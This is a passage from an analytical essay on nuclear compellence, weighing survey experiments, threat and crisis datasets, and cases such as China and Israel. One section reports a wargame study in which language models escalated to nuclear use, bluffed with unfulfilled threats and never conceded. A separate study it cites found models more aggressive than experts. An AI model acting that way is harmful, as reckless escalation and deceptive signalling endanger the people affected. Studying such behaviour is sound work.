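The respondents were members of the public, not leaders, and Cebul and colleagues cite research finding that policy elites are more patient, better at seeing an opponent's point of view and less inclined to gamble to avoid a loss. They still expect elites to respond in the same direction, and the respondents who most resembled elites gave similar results. The scenario seems a bigger limitation here. The islands were not American, nobody mentioned nuclear weapons, and every respondent faced a compellent demand. Without a deterrent version, the experiment cannot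 show that promises are harder to believe when the challenger is compelling rather than deterring.

Threats can also backfire by making people angry. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, in *Coercion and Provocation*, used survey experiments and found strong evidence that coercion can make a target more determined to resist. They have weaker evidence for the reasons, which seem to include honour, vengeance and concern for reputation. This is especially a problem for compellence that relies on continuing harm, since each new injury provokes the target again.

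### Language models with nuclear weapons

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises by having large language models play, in pairs, the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The scenarios included a contest over minerals, a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

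On every turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what to actually do. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation revealed both choices at once, so neither model could see the other's choice before making its own.

Nuclear pressure seldom made opponents back off:

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
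|---|---|---|
| Took any nuclear-level action, including an alert or a warning | 268 | 25% |
| Made an explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threat | 285 | 27% |
| Used nuclear weapons, or went higher on the ladder | 28 | 14% |

(For the last row, Payne also gives a figure of 18% in the main text, but his breakdown by model shows 4 cases out of 28.)

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. His figures for explicit threats do not show this directly, because the 73% of cases in which the opponent did not de-escalate include both opponents that escalated and opponents that carried on at the same level. De-escalation did not necessarily mean compliance either, since it could mean moving from a nuclear strike to a conventional offensive. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest being a symbolic gesture, and no model ever chose one,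 even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of choices.

The 27% success rate doesn't show whether compellent threats worked worse than deterrent ones, because Payne does not separate the two. One option in the games was to target the opponent's forces and demand its withdrawal, which is compellent. In one of the alliance games, GPT-5.2 made a deterrent threat, warning that it would respond to further advances or to nuclear use. (Claude, which was already using tactical nuclear weapons by then, interpreted the warning as a sign of weakness.) Payne describes nuclear use in the games as closer to compellence than deterrence, but he means that it gained territory, which is closer to brute force.

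The rules also discouraged backing down. On each turn, the side that had acted at the higher level of escalation gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that gave way to a threat could therefore lose territory at once. A side could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, as long as the other side did not do the same on that turn. Real leaders would not count the destruction of the enemy's cities as a win if their own were about to follow. The briefings also discouraged backing down, with warnings that allies would defect or that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation".

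GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 explicit threats, and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and its opponents learned to ignore its threats. It lost all four of its games without a deadline against the other models, despite having the larger nuclear arsenal.

In scenarios with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. In the minerals contest, whoever held more territory at the last turn won everything. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat, which fits the logic of critical risk. These games do not test Schelling's view that a compellent threat needs a deadline, because the deadline was part of the scenario rather than part of a demand.

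Payne also built into the game the loss of control that brinkmanship depends on. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way, once after choosing only to issue a final warning. Both sides faced this danger but seldom stopped because of it.

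Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all his findings. It is also doubtful how well the models stand in for people, who might have made some use of the eight concessions. Payne cites an experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario's description affected them a great deal.

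## Statistical comparisons of threats made with and without nuclear weapons

Between 1918 and 2001, about 20% of compellent threats made by nuclear-armed states won full compliance, compared with about 32% of those made by states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann report these figures in *Standoffs*, using Sechser's dataset of threats between states, and conclude that nuclear weapons do not help states compel. Other political scientists have compared crises instead of threats and found that nuclear weapons do help their owners win. The two groups studied much of the same history but disagree about which events to count and what winning means.

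### Which threats count, and which succeed

In every episode in Sechser's dataset, a challenger demanded a material change and threatened force, either in words or by moving troops or holding exercises. The dataset leaves out demands between states already at war, as well as raids and border clashes in which nobody demanded anything. Its 210 episodes include the Suez crisis of 1956 and a 1995 dispute between Eritrea and Yemen over the Hanish Islands.

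Several states sometimes made a demand together, so Sechser and Fuhrmann analyse 242 pairs of one challenger and one target. They write that the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. (Their lists of the individual cases add up to 51, but the success rate rounds to 20% either way.)

They count a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. They compare success rates directly and with a statistical model that controls for factors including the balance of conventional forces, the two states' history of conflict, whether the dispute concerned territory or leadership, and whether the challenger mobilised or demonstrated its forces.

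| Comparison | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Success when only the challenger has them | 16% | 33% |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against a non-nuclear target | 24% | 40% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Show of force when only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 75% | 75% |

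Nuclear-armed states had lower success rates in all four comparisons. The gap between 20% and 32% is statistically significant only at the 90% level, and the gap between 16% and 33% at the 95% level. The modelled fall from 41% to 29% is not significant, so we can't conclude from it that nuclear weapons make threats fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann claim only that the weapons do not make threats succeed more often.

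The data are still consistent with a modest benefit from nuclear weapons. With ten successes in 49 attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 34%, so the true rate could be slightly above the 32% for other states. This interval is too narrow because it treats joint threats as independent. In 1994 the United States, Britain and France together demanded that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo, and this one demand counts as three of the ten successes. Counting each joint demand once leaves seven successes in about 41 episodes, or 17%.

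Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no nuclear advantage when they counted the challengers' warheads, compared the two sides' arsenals, or left out everything before 1945. They still found none when they relaxed the definition of success to allow limited force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side, or when they also accepted partial compliance.

### The failures and the successes

Some of the 41 failures are striking because the target had little to lose by complying. North Korea seized an American naval ship, the *Pueblo*, in 1968, and Cambodia seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, in 1975. As with the Tehran embassy in 1979, the captors had no nuclear weapons and would have suffered little material harm by releasing their captives, but American threats did not get the captives back. British threats did not make Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Taliban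 refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001, even after the attacks of 11 September had given the United States an obvious reason to carry out its threat.

These cases are evidence against the idea that targets give way to every nuclear-armed challenger. But they do not show that a nuclear threat would have failed, because a target that was sure the United States would not use nuclear weapons over a ship had no reason to take the arsenal into account.

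Other failures are weaker evidence because the challenger hid its arsenal. Six of the 41 were South African demands in the 1980s that neighbouring countries stop supporting the African National Congress. South Africa did not disclose until 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. Another five were threats by Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has any. Their targets may have suspected that they had nuclear weapons, but neither state could openly use its arsenal as leverage. Without these 11 failures, the success rate for nuclear-armed challengers would be 25%, which is closer to the 32% for other states but still lower.

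The ten successes come from seven crises. Besides the Sarajevo demand, they include American threats that led to elections in the Dominican Republic in 1961, the return of Haiti's elected president in 1994 and the readmission of weapons inspectors to Iraq in 1997. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear threat, even an implicit one, in any of these four crises. They found implied nuclear threats only at Suez in 1956 and over Cuba in 1962, and consider the weapons' effect ambiguous in both.

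In the same lists, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in three of seven threats against targets that had nuclear weapons, but in only seven of 44 against targets that did not. If a nuclear monopoly gave a challenger leverage, we would expect a higher success rate against the targets without nuclear weapons. Seven cases are far too few to show that nuclear-armed targets are easier to coerce, but the 44 cases count against the narrower claim that nuclear weapons compel states that cannot retaliate in kind.

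### Escalation and territorial disputes

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed challengers were almost no readier to escalate than others, whereas they should be readier if nuclear weapons let a challenger win contests of risk. Nuclear-armed challengers made a show of force in 78% of cases and others in 74%, and having the only nuclear weapons in the dispute made no difference. Sechser and Fuhrmann got the same result from their statistical model when they used controls from a 2015 study by Kroenig and colleagues, which had found that nuclear weapons embolden challengers.

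This is only an indirect test of brinkmanship, because a show of force can be conventional. An aircraft carrier off the coast and a nuclear alert would both count as shows of force, but only the alert deliberately raises the risk of nuclear war. More directly, Sechser and Fuhrmann found significant nuclear brinkmanship in just two of the crises on their list of failures, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 2001–02. Their data therefore mostly show that challengers seldom try nuclear brinkmanship, and include too few examples to show how often it works.

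Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked for a nuclear advantage in disputes over territory, which a challenger would usually like to seize. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange with reviewers of their book, they describe using more than 300 military confrontations over disputed territory and roughly 1,500 rounds of negotiation. They report that these cases also support their view that nuclear weapons are of little use for compellence. Some of the disputes began before one side had the bomb and continued after it got one, so the researchers could observe any concessions that followed.

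### Studies that compare crises

Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reached the opposite conclusion in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), finding that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail in crises against opponents without nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues quote them as concluding that nuclear weapons "provide more than prestige, they provide leverage".

Beardsley and Asal used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records whether each participant's crisis ended in victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat. A participant can win without having made a demand.

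In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win, even after accounting for conventional forces and for how states come to be in nuclear crises. His 52 crisis pairs are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side. They come from 20 crises, some of which involved more than two nuclear powers.

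Kroenig's explanation is a version of critical risk. A state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, perhaps because it could destroy some of the enemy's weapons before the enemy launched them. Suppose that, compared with winning, a state would lose 10 by yielding and 200 in a nuclear war. It would accept at most a 5% risk of war rather than yield. If a larger arsenal cut the loss from war to 100, the state would accept up to 10%. It would still want to avoid a nuclear war, but it could hold out longer.

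Kroenig's argument differs from the claim that Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly criticise. It requires leaders to believe only that the side with less to lose will run a greater risk of nuclear war, not that anyone would start one deliberately. In his statistics, he counts the state with more warheads as superior, and he also uses a second measure based on each side's share of the warheads.

### Why the same history gives opposite answers

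Many of the crises in these studies contain no coercive threat. Sechser and Alexander Downes found in 2012 that about 85% of the observations in the International Crisis Behavior data had none. *Standoffs* gives the example of the Congo in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue civilians whom rebels had taken hostage. The Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, so Kroenig's analysis treats the episode as one nuclear power prevailing over another, even though the United States had made no demand of the Soviet Union and received no concession from it.

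The two approaches also treat military victory differently. Many studies of coercion count the 1991 Gulf War as a crisis victory for the United States and its partners, because they drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser's dataset counts it as a failed threat, which is right if the question is whether threats work. If the question is whether nuclear-armed states tend to get what they want by one means or another, the war belongs among the victories. (It cannot have affected Kroenig's 26 pairs, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.)

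Crisis victories also include successful deterrence. Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory. China had massed forces opposite Taiwan, the United States sent an aircraft carrier to deter an invasion, and no invasion came. If the carrier did prevent an invasion, it protected the status quo without extracting anything from China. Nuclear superiority could therefore be strongly linked to crisis victory even if superior states were good only at protecting what they and their allies already had.

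The studies also use different comparison groups. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare the success of challengers that have nuclear weapons with that of challengers that don't. Kroenig's main analysis compares the better-armed side with the worse-armed side when both have nuclear weapons. Having more warheads than a nuclear rival could help a state even if acquiring its first warhead gave it no new power to compel. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also tested for a benefit from having more warheads and found none, so the different comparisons cannot explain the whole disagreement.

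### How sturdy is the link between superiority and victory?

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reanalysed Kroenig's data in a draft Harvard paper, *Survivability not Superiority*, and found the result much less certain than he had reported.

Their first correction was statistical. Each pair of states appears twice in the data, and if one side wins, the other cannot. The 52 observations therefore contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. Kroenig had tried to allow for this by grouping the observations, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. His original result had a p-value of 0.003, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear about three times in a thousand if superiority made no difference. Correcting the groups raised the p-value to 0.039, and adjusting for the small number of groups raised it further to 0.072, just above the usual cut-off of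 0.05.

A p-value of 0.072 is a weak basis for a general claim about nuclear crises, though it does not show that superiority has no effect. The evidence is weaker still because the result depended on individual cases. Even with the more lenient adjustment, it lost significance when Higgins and colleagues left out any one of several crises, such as the 1979 crisis over Afghanistan, or when they left out Britain and France, which they considered too closely allied with the United States to treat as separate participants.

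Higgins and colleagues then questioned some of the coding. France is coded as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no usable arsenal. Israel is coded as one in the Six Day War of 1967, although American intelligence at the time reported no nuclear weapons in the region. Kroenig had changed the original coding of the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union from a stalemate to a Soviet victory. (Sechser's data code both Soviet threats from that year as failures.) Higgins and colleagues also doubted that anyone could say whether India or Pakistan had the larger arsenal in 1999 and 2001.

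To see how much these choices mattered, they simulated many versions of the dataset, each with a random selection of their corrections. The link between superiority and victory stopped being significant, even at the looser 10% level, if each correction had just a 5% chance of being right. This result is less damaging than it sounds because the p-value was already 0.072 before they changed any of the coding, so a small change could push it past 0.10. When they used only the two corrections that restored the dataset's original outcomes for the 1969 conflict and the Korean War, each needed about a 50% chance of being right for the link to lose significance at that level.

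A more serious problem is that the state with more warheads also had stronger conventional forces in every crisis except those over Angola and Afghanistan. Very few cases can therefore help determine whether states won because of their warheads or because of their armies, ships and aircraft. When Higgins and colleagues recorded only which side had stronger conventional forces, instead of each state's exact share of the two sides' capabilities, the p-value for nuclear superiority rose to 0.383.

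*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, and that nuclear superiority should play only a restricted role in such bargaining. The challenger has to be able to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, so these opportunities should be rare. When they do arise, a researcher who compares only warheads could easily attribute to nuclear weapons a success that conventional forces achieved.

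Higgins and colleagues found a more robust link between victory and an assured second-strike capability, the ability to survive an attack and retaliate. It remained significant at the 5% level in all but two versions of their analysis. They reason that a state whose weapons could be destroyed in a first strike has more to fear from escalation and so gives way sooner. Once both sides can retaliate, extra warheads may not matter much. This fits the idea that nuclear weapons mainly help a state to stand firm, but the analysis does not separate standing firm from extracting concessions. The estimates were also so imprecise that some effects could have been anywhere from almost zero to an increase of more than 80% in the chance of winning. Higgins and colleagues therefore advise extreme caution about any conclusion from these data, including their own.

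### Kroenig's defence

Kroenig answered related objections in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of his book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*. The political scientist Charles Glaser argued there that many of the 20 crises did not belong in the study because the chance of nuclear war was too small to have influenced either superpower. His examples were the crises over the Congo in 1964, a submarine base in Cuba in 1970, Angola in 1975 and a suspected delivery of fighter aircraft to Nicaragua in 1984.

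Kroenig replied that keeping only the most dangerous crises would bias the results. If nuclear superiority works, a weaker state may expect to lose and back down before the crisis becomes dangerous. Removing the mild crises would remove these successes. This is a good reason not to select crises by how far they escalated, but it does not justify including the Congo case, where the Soviet Union had nothing to back down from.

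Glaser also doubted that extra warheads matter much between two states that can each destroy the other. After tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, the economy and society might collapse, and further explosions would add little to the loss. Kroenig answered that millions of people could survive even a very large attack and that leaders would want to save them. He pointed out that American officials kept worrying about the nuclear balance when the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. Their worry is evidence that they thought superiority mattered, but they may have been wrong about how much it would help in a crisis.

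Glaser and Kroenig disagree less about smaller arsenals. Glaser accepts that the United States should have a bargaining advantage over North Korea if it can destroy most of the few warheads that could reach American territory. He considers this standard bargaining theory, while Kroenig considers it support for his own theory. We can't infer the size of the advantage from their agreement or from the theory.

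Reviewers also objected that a count of warheads is a poor measure of how much each side would suffer, because it leaves out factors such as the power of each warhead and the share of the population at risk. Kroenig said the count was only a stand-in for vulnerability to nuclear war, but the best one available for every nuclear-armed state in every year. He expected more detailed calculations to nearly always identify the same state as superior. This is plausible for the United States and North Korea, but less so for India and Pakistan, which Kroenig describes as roughly even today.

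### Kroenig's case against the threat data

In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) attacked Sechser's dataset, arguing that a new measure should agree with established ones and that this one produced bizarre results. In the main published analysis, neither side's nuclear weapons, nor the conventional balance, nor the stakes had a statistically significant effect on whether threats succeeded. The only factor that consistently did was a show of force.

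By his count, nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chance of success in 10 of 29 statistical models in the online appendix, and greater conventional strength did so in seven. He concluded that the data made military weakness look like an advantage and that scholars should stop using the data. Someone replying to the post counted 69 models and found the conventional balance significant at the 95% level in only one. The discussion did not settle why the counts differed.

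A surprising result is a reason to check a dataset, but it does not prove an error, and Kroenig's post does not identify any threat that Sechser coded wrongly. Kroenig also mocked the results by reversing the line from Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, that the strong do what they will and the weak suffer what they must. Another reader pointed out that the line comes from an episode in which Athens threatened the small island of Melos and Melos refused. Athens then conquered the island and killed its men. Kroenig agreed that the threat had failed. As in the Gulf War, the stronger side got its way by force after its threat did not work.

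Another possible explanation, from Sechser's bargaining model, is that stronger challengers demand more. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, the blog that hosted the debate, wrote that Sechser and Fuhrmann were essentially right to defend their result on conventional strength in this way. But the contributor added that they had not appreciated that, by the same argument, success rates could conceal the benefits of a nuclear arsenal as well as those of a strong army.

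In Goldgeier and colleagues' 2019 discussion, Kroenig describes a chapter of his book that examines when states make compellent threats and how those threats turn out, across all pairs of states in all years. He reports a strong correlation between nuclear superiority and making such threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to make them. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Kroenig compares states' arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not.

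### Nuclear weapons without nuclear threats

These studies compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, or states with larger and smaller arsenals, regardless of what those states threatened to do. None of them tests explicit nuclear threats. For example, the United States, Britain and France had nuclear weapons when they made a compellent threat in 1994, telling the Bosnian Serbs to withdraw their artillery, but they did not threaten to use those weapons.

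The 20% is therefore mostly a success rate for conventional threats by states that also owned nuclear weapons. In the introduction to his exchange with colleagues, Robert Trager compares such a state to a traffic officer with a gun in her holster. Drivers follow her directions, but probably not because of the gun. Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers, argued that overt nuclear threats have been too rare to support firm conclusions. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the theories they were testing do not require an explicit threat, since many of their opponents claim that merely having the weapons gives a state leverage. They are right that many opponents claim this, and their evidence against it is fairly strong. But Reiter's point still applies to the rarer case in which a challenger says it will use nuclear weapons and has some reason to mean it.

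The record also includes few desperate challengers. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann note that neither the challenger nor its government faced a threat to its survival in any of the 41 failures. They told Trager and colleagues that nuclear coercion might work better for a state with weak conventional forces, or one whose survival was in danger. Their example is Pakistan threatening to strike New Delhi if Indian troops were advancing on Islamabad. They think India would have to take that threat seriously, but Pakistan would be using it to prevent its own conquest rather than to gain something new.

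## What success rates leave out

A state can have a low success rate and still usually get its way. Nuclear-armed challengers won full compliance with 20% of their threats, against 32% for other challengers. These rates cover only demands backed by a threat of force, so they leave out whatever a target gave up before anyone threatened it. They also count a demand for a ship the same as a demand for a country.

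### Targets that yield early

Suppose that 100 countries each have a dispute with a nuclear-armed state, and another 100 each have one with a state that has no nuclear weapons. In the first group, 60 countries give way early because they expect a threat, so the nuclear-armed state never has to make one. It threatens the 40 that hold out, and eight yield. In the second group, only ten give way early, and 29 of the other 90 yield when threatened. The success rates of the threats are 20% and 32%, the same as the real rates. But the nuclear-armed state gets its way in 68 disputes, and the other state in only 39.

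These numbers are invented, but they show how a selection effect could mislead us. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the threats we observe don't come from a random sample of the situations in which states could have made them. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) used the idea to explain a dispute over how often deterrence works in a crisis. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had studied crises in which one state threatened to defend another, and counted 34 successes in 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history, accepted only ten of the cases and found at most two successes.

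Both pairs of researchers thought they disagreed about how to read the historical record. Fearon argues that the low success rate is what we should expect given how Lebow and Stein chose their cases. They dropped many crises because they doubted that one side or the other seriously intended to fight. The crises that remained were mostly between determined opponents, where even a sincere threat is likely to fail.

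Fearon's reasoning begins with the harm that leaders suffer, often through criticism at home, when they make a threat and then back down. A state that only hopes for an easy gain will avoid starting a crisis if it expects resistance, so a state that expects resistance and starts one anyway probably cares a great deal about the issue. The defender can infer this and has less reason to bluff. Its counterthreat is therefore more likely to be sincere, but its opponent has already accepted the risk of a fight. Fearon compares a crisis to a filter that gradually separates out the more motivated states. Across many crises, credible threats will tend to be correlated with failure, although in any one crisis a more credible threat would still work better than a less credible one.

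Fearon illustrates this with two crises involving Germany and its allies. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight rather than accept its ultimatum. Serbia's mobilisation showed that it would fight, but Austria-Hungary had already allowed for that and went ahead. In 1903, Germany was using gunships to make Venezuela pay its debts and did not expect the United States to resist. When the Americans massed warships in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, even though it was far from clear that President Theodore Roosevelt would go to war over it. Fearon chose these crises to show the logic at work, so they illustrate it more than they test it.

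Both examples concern deterrence during a crisis, but the same logic applies to compellence. A country that fears a nuclear-armed state can give way early or avoid provoking it. In his 1994 article *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon had already challenged the conventional view that military threats are more likely to work when the balance of power or interests favours the state making them.

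Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Downes and Glaser accept that a state may not bother to threaten a target that it expects to refuse, which would leave mostly the easier targets in the data. In the comments on Kroenig's critique at Duck of Minerva, a reader suggested that weak states avoid crises unless the odds favour them, because losing to a stronger state could be devastating. If so, states without nuclear weapons would have a higher success rate partly because they attempt less. Kroenig replied that selection did not explain the results, and cited Sechser and Fuhrmann's own online appendix. Another participant answered that such effects are very hard to deal with without an experiment.

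### Three checks on the threat data

Sechser and Fuhrmann address this problem in *Standoffs*. Their main concern is that nuclear-armed states might pick harder fights, over things that targets are especially unwilling to give up. They can't run an experiment that assigns nuclear weapons at random, so they use three substitutes.

Most of the failed threats by nuclear-armed states, like those over the *Pueblo* and the *Mayaguez*, asked for little that mattered to the target's security. Across the whole dataset, 51% of the demands by nuclear-armed challengers concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% of the demands by other challengers. By this measure, nuclear-armed states made easier demands, so the difficulty of their demands does not explain their lower success rate.

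This does not rule out the kind of selection that Fearon describes, which depends on how determined the target is. North Korea knew that the United States had nuclear weapons when it seized the *Pueblo*. A government easily frightened by American power would have left the ship alone. If only stubborn targets end up in crises with nuclear-armed states, we should expect them to refuse even minor demands.

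Sechser and Fuhrmann also examined high-stakes and low-stakes crises separately and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either. This again sorts threats by the issue in dispute, not by the target's determination. Only about 25 of the 49 nuclear-armed challengers made demands over territory or leadership, so the comparison rests on few cases and could easily miss a moderate advantage.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's last check comes closest to dealing with Fearon's problem. They used a statistical model that estimates the chance that a state will make a threat together with the chance that the threat will succeed. They write that this addresses the possibility that nuclear-armed states coerce others without having to threaten them. The result hardly changed, and they also found with this model that nuclear-armed states are no more likely than others to make threats.

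Success rates leave out concessions made before anyone issues a threat. If a neighbour quietly drops a claim to avoid trouble, the dataset records no threat, and that year looks the same as one in which nobody wanted anything. A joint model of when states make threats and whether those threats succeed can improve the estimate of how well threats work, but it cannot count concessions that are missing from the data. The finding about how often states make threats doesn't settle the matter either. Nuclear weapons could make their owners more willing to demand things and their neighbours more willing to yield first, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the frequency of threats unchanged.

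Another weakness of the usual joint models is that they assume each factor steadily raises or steadily lowers the chance of success. Signorino and Tarar (2006), using data from two earlier studies of deterrence crises, report that many factors in a deterrence decision do not affect the chance of war this way. As a challenger grows stronger, for instance, it might succeed more often until it starts to demand so much that targets refuse more often. A researcher using a model that allows only one direction of effect could then conclude that strength makes no difference. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, had noted that selection models were becoming popular before it was clear how they related to statistical models of strategic behaviour.

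Downes and Glaser think selection undermines both sides of the nuclear debate. If states weigh each other's arsenals and interests before they enter a crisis, those that stay in will be fairly evenly matched in strength and commitment, and their arsenals will no longer predict who wins. The nuclear balance should matter more when a nuclear threat surprises the target, which had not allowed for it when deciding whether to stay in. Such threats would better show the weapons' effect, but Downes and Glaser count only ten nuclear compellent threats of any kind since 1945.

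### How much the challenger asks for

Success rates can also mislead even when every threat is on record. The contributor to the blog debate who raised the size of demands gave an example with two challengers, each disputing a territory with a defender. The strong challenger would expect to end a war with 80% of the territory, and the weak one with 20%. Neither knows how much its defender minds fighting. War is equally likely to cost the defender the equivalent of 10% of the territory or only 1%.

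| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Share it would hold after a war | 80% | 20% |
| Largest demand that any defender would accept | 81% | 21% |
| Largest demand that a war-averse defender would accept | 90% | 30% |
| Success rate of the larger demand | 50% | 50% |
| Average share if it makes the larger demand | 85% | 25% |

If both challengers make the larger demand, each succeeds half the time. But the strong one ends up with 90% when the defender accepts and 80% after a war when the defender refuses, while the weak one ends up with 30% and 20% in the same two cases. Observing 500 crises of each kind would give us a more precise estimate of the same 50% success rate, but not how much each challenger got.

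A challenger that succeeds more often can still gain less. Suppose a war would cost the strong challenger 2% of the territory's value and the weak one 10%. For the strong challenger, the larger demand is worth 84 on average, which is better than the 81 it could get for sure. For the weak one, the larger demand is worth only 20, so it prefers a sure 21. The weak challenger succeeds every time and the strong one half the time, yet the strong one gains four times as much on average.

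As in Sechser's bargaining model, a weapon that only hurts could lead its owner to demand more without making success more likely. If the weak challenger acquired one that doubled the defender's cost of war, its larger demand would rise from 30% to 40%, and defenders would still accept it half the time, provided they believed the challenger would use the weapon.

Sechser's dataset does not measure how much each challenger asked for. In 1965 China demanded that India withdraw from outposts in Kashmir, and in 1990 the United States demanded that Iraq withdraw from all of Kuwait. The dataset counts each demand as one failure. The split between 51% and 72% gives some reason to doubt that nuclear-armed states ask for more, but it does not distinguish a demand for an outpost from a demand for a whole country. The blog contributor suggested that the United States might fail often because it is rich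 and secure enough to make demands it knows its opponents may refuse.

That is possible, but the argument would excuse any low success rate, so it needs evidence of what nuclear-armed states actually gained. The example also overstates how well they would do after a refusal. The strong challenger can take 80% of the territory by force, but a state that relied on its nuclear weapons alone would get nothing. In the *Pueblo* and Tehran crises, the United States made a threat, the target refused, and the threat brought no partial gain that a success rate could have hidden.

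### Concessions that nobody demanded

A state might gain from nuclear weapons without making any demand. *General Nuclear Compellence* (Anderson, Debs and Monteiro, 2019) calls this general compellence, by analogy with general deterrence. When a state acquires nuclear weapons, any conflict involving it becomes more dangerous for everyone, so its adversaries may make concessions to improve relations. Its allies may offer it more protection so that it never needs to use the weapons, or they may distance themselves to avoid being dragged into a nuclear war.

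A new nuclear state's gains should depend on how likely it seems to use the weapons. A state that is already stronger than its adversaries can win with conventional forces, so others have little new to fear. A weaker state with a firmly committed ally was already under that ally's nuclear protection, so its own weapons add little to the danger, though they make it less dependent on the ally. The effects should be largest when a weak state with little protection gets the bomb. Its ally will do more for it if the ally cares about its security, and will keep its distance otherwise. Either way, its adversaries should have reason to make concessions.

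| State | Position when it acquired the weapon | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| France | Weak, with a committed ally | More independence from the ally |
| China | Weak, with an ally unwilling to do more | Distance from the ally, concessions from adversaries |
| Israel | Weak, with an ally willing to do more | More help from the ally, concessions from adversaries |
| South Africa | Stronger than its adversaries | Little or no effect |

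France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's command structure, and asked the alliance to remove its bases from French soil. The United States had to accept this. But France was withdrawing its own forces and reclaiming its own territory, which it might have managed without a bomb. It had begun pulling air units out of NATO's command in September 1960, four years before its nuclear bombers were fully operational. France's better relations with Moscow did not last, and after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 it moved back towards its allies.

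China's case matters more because the concession came from an adversary. In December 1963 a senior American official said there was no prospect of better relations while Beijing insisted that Washington break with Taiwan. China tested a bomb in October 1964. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, offered to withdraw two-thirds of US military personnel on Taiwan soon after the Vietnam War ended, and to stop advocating separate status for the island. President Nixon confirmed these concessions the following February and did not insist that China settle the Taiwan question peacefully.

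Anderson and colleagues have some evidence that Nixon was thinking about nuclear danger. In 1967 he published an article warning of a nuclear confrontation with China, and on the way to Beijing he wrote in his diary that both sides wanted to reduce the danger of conflict. Anderson and colleagues admit that Washington also wanted help against the Soviet Union and a way out of Vietnam. These motives could have produced the same deal, and Kissinger made his offer nearly seven years after the Chinese test.

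In Israel's case, the benefit can be measured in dollars. American arms sales to Israel averaged about $80 million a year between 1960 and 1967, and $1.1 billion a year between 1969 and 1973. Israel had nuclear weapons by May 1967, and Anderson and colleagues describe a bargain in which it kept them secret and Washington met its needs for conventional arms. The historian Avner Cohen considers the weapons "perhaps the single most important cause" of the stronger American commitment. William Quandt, a former member of the National Security Council staff, said in 1991 that American policymakers had long worried that an Israel short of conventional arms would have to rely on nuclear ones. But the Six Day War came between the two periods, so the weapons cannot account for the whole increase.

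South Africa built its first device in 1979 and hoped to use it to draw in the United States. P. W. Botha, one of the leaders behind the programme, later said, "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running." Instead, Congress imposed broad sanctions in 1986, over the president's veto. South Africa did sign non-aggression pacts with Swaziland and Mozambique, but Anderson and colleagues see no obvious role for the bomb in either. The theory predicts this result because South Africa had been outspending Angola, its main adversary, five to one on its armed forces, but American hostility to apartheid would also explain it.

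### How much the four cases prove

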